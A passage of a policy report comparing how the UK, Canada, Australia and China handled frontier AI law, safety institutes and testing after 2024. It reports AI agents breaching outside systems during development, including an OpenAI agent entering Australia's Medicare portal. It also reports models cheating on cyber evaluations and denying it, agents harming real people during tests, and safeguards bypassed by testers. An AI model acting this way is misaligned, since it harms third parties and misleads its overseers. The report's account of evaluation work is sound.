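In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer as they sought to align with Trump's administration. The bill had therefore missed its first date after Trump won the election but before he took office. In June Kyle postponed it again, by at least a year, and said he wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That probably made a bill less likely, because copyright was the most contested AI question in Parliament. Disagreement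 over copyright had just delayed a data bill, which the two Houses passed back and forth.

No such bill came. Hansen writes that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, instead put forward a "Regulating for Growth" bill, and that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government had adopted "deregulation to support growth" as its mantra. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that members of the House of Lords were frustrated that the promised legislation had not appeared, and finds no progress under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, either.

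Burnham's ministers have talked about legislation more than Starmer's did in his last year. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that by September officials had told developers that Britain expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate to get it.

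On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill. It argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law mostly applies to AI when somebody uses it, so responsibility falls on users and not on the companies that design the models. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block a dangerous one. The committee wanted a single regulator, duties that grow with the risk, and a list of prohibitions whose details would be left to public consultation. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the list extends to the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence.

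Most of the committee's report concerns discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision, so the bill the committee wants is much closer to the European AI Act than to the short law Labour promised in 2024. Ministers may find such a broad bill easier to refuse. The information commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", and the government's reply of 20 November also emphasised the existing regulators.

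Narayan gave a different reason at Labour's conference in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which falls well short of a ban. Even if Narayan were right about training, his argument does not cover models trained abroad, which are the ones British companies and public services mostly use.

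Later in October he announced that the government would consider how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The government could use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

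Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what is probably the same amendment as much broader. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. For example, if a British energy company built a control system on a model from Orrin, the invented developer from the earlier examples, officials could treat Orrin as a critical supplier to the energy company, which would bring it under these powers. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament almost no time to examine it. Her objection is reasonable, because the clause might become the first binding British power over frontier developers and most members would have had one day to debate it.

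It would still only partly replace the promised bill. The powers depend on a link to an essential service and on regulations that ministers have yet to write. They concern cybersecurity, so any coverage of a model that helps someone make a pathogen would be accidental. The government has also turned down proposals to go further. Some members of the Lords proposed a single regulator, which the government was rejecting, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

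A separate bill from Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, would prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system able to cause serious damage to the country's security. The first debate on the bill's principles, known as the second reading, was due on 13 November. The government did not support the bill, and bills from individual members rarely become law without that support.

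On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the government wanted international agreement on common principles before a national AI bill. He hoped to reach an agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain hosts the summit of the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that there was no timetable for a bill. Burnham conceded that some safeguards might have to start before the summit, and that the cyber bill does not deal with all the challenges of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of the appearance, he warned that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control.

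This is the hardest of the ministers' reasons to reconcile with the danger they describe, because waiting a year for a summit is risky if the tipping point is close. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump had told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. By seeking agreement first, the government has therefore given Washington considerable influence over when Britain legislates. Nearly all the companies concerned are foreign, so Burnham might argue that a British rule would do little good alone, but the EU regulates the same companies without waiting for other governments.

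### Canada: an Act that lapsed

Canada came closest to a law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as one part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the country's privacy law. The Act centred on "high-impact" systems. Under its terms, a company responsible for such a system would have had to:

- find, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of biased results;
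- check that its safeguards worked, and keep records;
- publish a plain description of the system;
- tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke these duties would have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

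This law's original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Parliament would have passed it without knowing what the term meant. In November 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. He also proposed that developers of general-purpose systems be required to assess and reduce foreseeable harms before release. The amended Act would have covered frontier models, but it was not aimed at frontier risk in particular. It had no compute threshold, and it defined harm as injury, damage to property or economic loss suffered by an individual. That definition suits cases such as a rejected loan application better than large-scale harms such as a citywide power cut.

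The Act never reached a final vote. A House of Commons committee was still reviewing Bill C-27 when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed all unfinished government bills. Mondaq's *Finding The Balance* (2026) dates the Act's death to the dissolution of Parliament in March, before an election. Either date is defensible, because members can vote to revive a bill after a prorogation but not after a dissolution. The January date matters more for the question of American influence, because it fell 14 days before Trump's inauguration. Trudeau resigned because he had lost his party's support, for reasons unrelated to AI.

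A different government later decided not to bring the Act back. Mark Carney won the April 2025 election for the same party and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May. In June, Solomon suggested that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI, according to *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs* (Karadeglija, 2026). He also said that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that Canada would have to build up regulation in steps. These remarks were unusually direct for a minister, and they give American policy some part in the decision, though he cited China as well.

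In place of the Act, Solomon promised a national strategy by the end of 2025. Officials consulted for 30 days, received more than 11,000 comments and used AI to sort them. Critics complained that the advisory task force leaned towards industry. The strategy, *AI for All*, came out in June 2026 with an initial C$2.7 billion. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) lists what the November budget added or confirmed. The government will help Canadian companies get 500 megawatts of computing capacity and will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. It is also putting C$150 million into LawZero, a Montreal organisation that works on safe AI.

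In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon said the strategy's principles were trust, opportunity and sovereign control, and that Canada needed rules to protect children, personal information and privacy. His government has introduced bills on privacy, faked images and social media, and he said in September that a planned Canada Digital Safety Commission would have "teeth" (Nichols (2026), *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Canada is still moving to regulate technology companies for other harms, but it dropped the one bill that would have imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models before release.

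Canada's general laws still apply to AI. The federal privacy act protects personal data and human rights law forbids discrimination, whether a person or a program is involved. Quebec also lets people ask a human to review a fully automated decision, and since January 2026 Ontario employers have had to disclose when they use AI to screen job applicants. No Canadian law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

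Canada's foreign policy on AI safety now goes well beyond its law. In September 2026 Carney signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that a global AI safety board had become more urgent, but he would not say whether one was certain to be created (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). Like Burnham, he was asking other governments to help create safeguards that his own had not enacted.

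### Australia: ten guardrails that stayed on paper

In September 2024 Ed Husic, the Australian industry minister, published a proposals paper with ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations that develop or deploy such AI would have to:

1. make someone accountable for compliance and publish how this works;
2. run a process to find and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
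4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or with its decisions;
7. let people affected by a decision challenge it;
8. share what they know about risks with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo an assessment that certifies compliance.

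The paper treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk in their own right because nobody can foresee all their uses. This classification made the guardrails relevant to frontier risk. The fourth and fifth would have required testing and human control of the most capable models, and the tenth would have required developers to prove that they had complied. The paper left open whether to add these duties to existing laws one by one or to pass a single AI act. Husic also published a nearly identical voluntary standard so that companies could begin before any law existed.

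Ministers never turned the paper into a bill. Tim Ayres replaced Husic after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until ministers had finished checking existing laws for gaps, and keeping AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 followed that advice in substance. Ministers said that Australia's existing laws, which apply to any technology, were a strong enough base, and that sector regulators should deal with AI harms in their own fields. The government kept the voluntary standard, and the only new body was the AI safety institute.

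The government abandoned that position in two steps. On 15 July 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced Australian Standards for AI, which Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* (2026) describes as a shift from voluntary guidance to mandatory national regulation. He spoke a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so that attack cannot have prompted the speech. Most of the speech covered other subjects, such as copyright, data centres' energy use and workers' protections. Albanese's main worry was dependence on foreign companies, and he warned against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security" to them.

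The Australian government set out duties for frontier developers on 10 November, after learning that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Companies would have to secure their models at every stage, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish a safety framework, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator could impose large penalties. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Mayger, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026).

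These duties are narrower than the 2024 guardrails because they apply only to frontier companies, but they are stricter for those companies. Ministers have not yet published a bill, a threshold for which models are covered, a start date or the size of the penalties. Labour's 2024 promise in Britain left out the same details.

### Reasons and dates

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
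| Plan before January 2025 | Binding rules for a few frontier developers | High-impact systems, with general-purpose systems added in 2023 | Ten guardrails, covering advanced general-purpose models |
| How far it got | Never introduced | Lapsed in committee | Consultation paper only |
| Set aside, relative to Trump's inauguration | First date missed before it; postponed weeks after | Lapsed 14 days before; not revived after | Over ten months after |
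| Main reason ministers gave | Changed several times; since November 2026, international agreement first | Too much stress on warnings and regulation; the economy should benefit | Existing laws are a strong enough base |
| What stayed in force | Data protection, equality, consumer and sector law; voluntary testing | Privacy, human rights and sector law | General law, sector regulators, voluntary standard |
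| Position in December 2026 | No timetable for an AI bill; some powers in a cyber bill | No frontier bill planned | Frontier bill announced, not published |

Canada's bill died before Trump took office, so its death was not a response to his administration's retreat from frontier AI safety. The dates leave open whether the UK and Australia could have shelved their rules for that reason. They show less about why all three governments chose not to introduce a bill at any point in 2025.

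Some of the reasons ministers gave are easier to test than others. Australia's claim that existing law was enough could be checked against events, and the government stopped making it within eight months. Solomon's concern for the economy is a judgment about priorities, and he has kept to it while adding rules on other harms. British ministers have given a series of reasons for not legislating. They first wanted to refine the bill, then to broaden it, then to see whether voluntary testing would fail, then to avoid legislating for its own sake, and finally to secure agreement abroad. Some of these changes reflect a new prime minister and new circumstances. Still, a government that finds a new reason each time the last one weakens probably has a main reason it has not stated. Hughes reports a possible explanation from Darren Jones, who served in Starmer's cabinet and thinks ministers want to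 stay "in lock step" with Washington partly because Britain's institute gets special access to American models.

### Whether an institute makes up for the missing law

All three countries have an institute that studies frontier models, and one could argue that this matters more than a statute. The best example is the British institute, which gets access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before their public release under voluntary agreements. Narayan says that no other country outside the United States has access to almost every Western frontier model. The European Commission has a binding law but was still negotiating with Anthropic over access in May 2026. This suggests that a trusted institute can get access sooner than a regulator.

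Smith adds that rules can limit Britain's access to the foreign models it depends on. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7% and may also explain much of the EU's 11%. The AI Act can account for at most part of the four-percentage-point difference.

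The case for relying on an institute is weaker once testing is over. Suppose Orrin gives the British institute a new model, and the institute's staff find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. They can tell Orrin and warn ministers, but if Orrin decides to release the model anyway, neither the institute nor any regulator can stop it. Orrin could also decline to submit its next model. In the European Union, the Commission could restrict the model or fine the company, though it has not yet done either to any developer.

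Another limit is that outside institutes usually see a model only after the company's own training and tests. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during that earlier period, so an institute could have learned of the break-ins only if the company chose to report them. Australia is the clearest test, because its government had explicitly chosen an institute and existing law over new duties. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal in June, and the company told Australia in September, through a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

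A legal duty would not necessarily have produced a quicker report, since OpenAI missed a filing under the European law. But the Commission can now fine a company for such a failure. Albanese could call the incident "completely unacceptable" and complain to the company's chief executive, but he had no reporting rule to enforce.

Ministers' behaviour suggests that they have drawn much the same conclusion. British officials, with better access than anyone else in Europe, still threatened legislation to secure transparency. The Australian government now plans to have its institute carry out independent assessments and a new regulator enforce the duties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Without testers, a regulator would have to trust what companies write about their own models, which critics say already happens in the EU. The Australian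 Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find enough qualified people to do the testing.

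## Safety institutes outside the United States after 2024

Every government that had an AI safety institute at the end of 2024 still had one two years later, and by then France, India and Australia had set up their own. Counting the institutes is not very informative, though, because they differ so much in size. The British one employs more than a hundred technical staff, while the French one is a standing arrangement between existing agencies. In the table, a dash marks a figure that is not reliably known.

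| Government and present name | Founded | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year, plus £120m from the 2026 Budget | Over 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary, usually before release |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | – | About 30 in 2025 | None | Voluntary |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | – | About 30 planned at opening | None of its own, though the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis | Voluntary |
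| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | – | None | Voluntary |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9m | – | None; a planned regulator would use its assessments | Voluntary |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | S$50m for the research centre it grew out of | – | None | Voluntary |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | ₹205m for the programme it belongs to | Spread across universities and institutes | None | Voluntary |
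| France: INESIA | January 2025 | No separate budget | Drawn from four existing bodies | None of its own | Voluntary |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 125 in 2025 | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and propose fines | By legal power since August 2026 |

The AI Office only partly belongs in the table because it is a regulator that also evaluates models. Among the others, Canada's institute has a budget of about US$7 million a year, and India set aside roughly $2.4 million over five years for its whole programme on trustworthy AI. Most governments have therefore paid for a small group of experts who can follow the subject, advise ministers and take part in joint projects. Only Britain has paid for an organisation that can regularly test the newest models by itself, so most of the evidence on whether frontier work shrank after 2024 is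 British.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British institute's first plan, in 2023, listed four subjects for evaluation: abilities useful for weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He said they do study AI's potential to help with chemical and biological weapons, its use in cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control".

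So the mandate lost part of one subject out of four. The AI Security Institute also gained work. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* reports a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Some research on society survived too. The institute features a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*.

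Britain dropped bias and free speech from its institute's work three days after Vance's speech. This may have been a courtesy to the new administration in Washington, since those were the subjects most likely to annoy it. Trump's order of January 2025 had called for AI "free from ideological bias". But Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name almost four months before the United States did the same, so it was not copying the American change. The subjects it dropped were also not frontier risks.

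### What the institute has tested since

By the spring of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of results. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the main figures. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, when one first finished a task that calls for up to ten years' experience. Testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours with a later generation, but they found a way round every system they tried.

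The tests were harder in 2026. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended computer network. The institute then built stronger simulations, ending with Zero Energy, and published the results from that one on 1 December.

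Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months on it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. The company's office, management and research systems have separate user accounts, and the internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The model starts on an attacker's computer, connected to the network but without a password. To succeed, it must recover the scrambled password of the research system's chief administrator. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier simulations but not in this one.

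OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in the year, never succeeded.

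Several features of the test favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no human defenders were watching, and one Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as a computer inside the network, which gave them a better start than the designers had intended. But the testers think their figures understate what the models can do, and a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. The test does not show that AI can break into any well-run company. It is much clearer evidence that the institute's cyber evaluation became more demanding after the renaming, and that its staff were willing to publish a result that proved their own forecast wrong.

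The institute also studies models that misbehave without being told to. In July 2026 its staff tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A month later the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. Staff had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), a post of 1 October, announced that most evaluation could resume after staff had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them.

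However, nearly all of the best-known published results of 2026 are about hacking. Outsiders can learn much less about work on biological weapons, partly because detailed results would help people trying to build them. Cyber work clearly grew, but the evidence that biology work grew is mostly funding.

### Access that depends on Washington

This testing requires access to the models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing of one of its models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, told a parliamentary committee that he still had early access to some of the most capable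 models, including GPT-6 Astra.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies to hold back their new models until American officials had tested them. An unnamed American official called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the British government played down its importance.

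On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

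For a few weeks, Britain's institute, the best-funded in the world, risked losing access to the newest American models, although British policy had not changed. Access is a poor measure of a government's priorities, because the companies control it and Washington can influence those companies.

Early access also gives governments less warning than it once did. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, their government may have about half a year before an open-weight model offers everyone a similar ability, without the safeguards a company can impose on its own service.

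### The money

Press reports put the American centre's budget at $10 million or $15 million a year and the British institute's at $80 million to almost $90 million. The British figures differ because the budget changes by year. DSIT's (2025) research budget plans give the institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, or about $88 million and $80 million at $1.33 to the pound.

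The Associated Press puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million, in line with the up to $10 million that Congress set aside for it in the 2024 budget. The higher figure comes from Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* and may include money from other parts of NIST. By either figure, Britain spends about six to eight times as much, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one, according to Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite.

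The gap between the two countries is old, and Britain did not at first plan to increase its funding. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations". In cash terms it is 9% less than in 2025/26, and with inflation at 2% it would be worth about £55 million by the last year. Ministers had included the institute's four-year total of £240 million in a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Testing and safety research therefore made up 12% of that money, and the rest went to areas such as computing power and a fund for British AI companies. In mid-2025, Britain was holding its frontier work steady and putting new money into growth.

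HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises Britain's AI safety institute an additional £120 million from the 2026 Budget but does not say over what period. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute will have £100 million a year, 50% more than in 2025/26.

10 Downing Street uses a larger number. It credits the Budget with another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Readers could easily take this for a testing budget, but most of it is for something else. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists four relevant items:

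- £120 million for the AI Security Institute;
- £165 million for a biosecurity programme, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £154 million for cyber defences;
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

These come to £479 million, close enough to the £500 million to suggest that they are what Downing Street had in mind, though its description leaves out biosecurity. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, uses a slightly different list and counts more than £415 million for AI security, also including £120 million for the institute. That £120 million is about a quarter of the £500 million, but it must also cover research and technical standards, so less than a quarter pays for testing models. The new agentic unit also deals with frontier risk, but only after something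 has gone wrong.

### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. India and China were not founding members. According to Lee and Hedlin, China has no single specialised body that does the work of a safety institute.

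The members' main joint product has been a series of tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. They wanted to see whether different teams would get the same results from the same model, which is difficult because small differences in how a team words a question or marks a reply can change the score.

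Nine members carried out the next exercise in early 2025, without the United States. They translated thousands of prompts and tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, to see whether the models' safeguards held up outside English. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in the other languages, which a company that tests only in English would miss. For example, if a model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with a fraud in English but only 80 in Malay, it would be four times as likely to help in Malay. The members also found that an AI model used to mark the answers made enough mistakes to need human checking.

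A third exercise in July 2025 moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaked personal data, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The United States was again absent, although it remained a member.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The word "safety" had become awkward because the two largest members had both dropped it from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the joint tests fairly, since they were always about how to measure. But the old name made the purpose of the measuring clear to the public, and the group has a reason not to mention that purpose because it must keep the United States as a member.

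The network's record is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk. The first two exercises used open models that were already on the internet, so the members were checking their methods, not deciding whether a new model was safe to release. Those exercises mattered most to the smaller institutes, which could not have run them alone. Eight other governments and the European Commission's staff continued without the Americans, which is modest evidence that they were not following the American retreat. If they had been, they would probably have let the tests lapse in the spring of 2025, when the American institute's future was in doubt.

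### What an institute can reveal about priorities

Funding and staffing an institute is better evidence of a government's commitment than speeches, because it costs money. Britain's ministers praised growth throughout 2025 and 2026 but still paid for an institute that kept reporting uncomfortable findings, including in the November 2026 letter that warned about human control. The institute's publications are similar evidence. It needs developers' goodwill to get access to their models, so it takes a small risk of losing that access each time it reports that the models cheat or break into networks.

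An institute's budget is weaker evidence than binding rules that a government puts safety ahead of industry, because industry may like the institute. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the UK's institute before the Budget and called the increase a "welcome win". Voluntary testing places little burden on companies and gives them an official opinion of their products, so a government can fund it generously without disappointing any of them, whereas binding rules would force it to choose between safety and industry.

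The reaction to Zero Energy shows the same limit. On the day the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, advised British organisations to take old systems offline, fix weaknesses within hours and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy technology chief as admitting that the advice was not new, only more urgent. The advice was sensible, but it was addressed only to the possible victims, not to OpenAI.

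## China's international statements on AI risk

China could not follow the American retreat as an ally could, because it had never joined the network of governments that tested models together and Washington was already restricting its access to advanced chips. Its position still matters because China was the obvious candidate to take over that role when the United States stopped promoting frontier safety abroad. Chinese leaders have mentioned AI risk regularly since 2023, usually in texts mainly about development.

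### From the Initiative to the Action Plan

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government published eleven proposals on how countries should govern AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a plainer statement on loss of control than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It also calls for a system of testing based on levels of risk and joint action against terrorists who misuse AI, and it supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN asked for the text to go to every member of the General Assembly, according to his letter in United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

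Much of the Initiative concerns who may develop AI, and on what terms. China called for equal rights to develop and use AI, and for open-source release. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, almost certainly a reference to American export controls on chips. The harms it listed included the use of AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Beijing's concept of AI risk therefore includes threats to a government's political control, which most safety institutes do not count as frontier risk.

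Premier Li Qiang announced the next major text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that the White House had released its own AI Action Plan a few days earlier. The Chinese plan has 13 points, which the table sorts by main subject.

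| Main subject | Points | What China called for |
|---|---|---|
| Access, infrastructure and development | 9 (points 1 to 7, 9 and 12) | Innovation, use of AI in industry and public services, data centres and clean power, open source, shared data, energy efficiency, help for developing countries |
| Standards and forums | 3 (points 8, 11 and 13) | Common technical standards, the United Nations' AI bodies, exchanges between companies and researchers |
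| Safety | 1 (point 10) | Risk assessment, testing, information sharing, emergency response |

The number of points that concern safety depends on how strictly one sorts them, because seven of the other twelve contain a clause on safety or security, such as one on regular safety assessments of AI in public services. Perhaps the most useful is in the point on developing countries, where China proposed platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. A government without its own testers could then rely on another country's results, if it trusted that country.

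Point 10 calls for measures that a safety institute could help carry out. These include timely risk assessment, different levels of oversight for different kinds of AI, and a system for testing and evaluating risks. Countries would also share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The other measures are making AI easier to interpret and keeping records that make misuse traceable.

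The plan does not mention any frontier risk, including biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks by AI systems, or a model that escapes its operators. It sets no capability thresholds and does not call for testing before release. It mentions "controllability" twice, both times in a list of aims, and drops the 2023 line telling developers to keep AI under human control. The plan does about as well as the Paris statement, which China had signed five months earlier, on the questions this report used to assess the summit texts.

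The complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures are gone too, replaced by a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The drafters most likely wanted a text that as many governments as possible could accept, since both the warnings and the accusations became milder. This does not look like following Washington, whose plan from the same week was about winning a race.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

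At the same conference in 2025, China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The number of founding members later reached 38.

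The most detailed account of the organisation's rules is by Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy specialist who advises on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China. Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, or 26 votes if all 38 members vote. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and intends to help align technical standards. Its only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat, so it has no standing panel of independent scientists. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no binding arbitration.

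Sytnik also notes that companies and individuals, as well as governments, may give money if the council approves, and that the agreement doesn't limit any one donor's share. China hosts the headquarters and is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. Equal votes may therefore not give members equal influence, because whoever funds and staffs the secretariat can shape a proposal long before the council votes.

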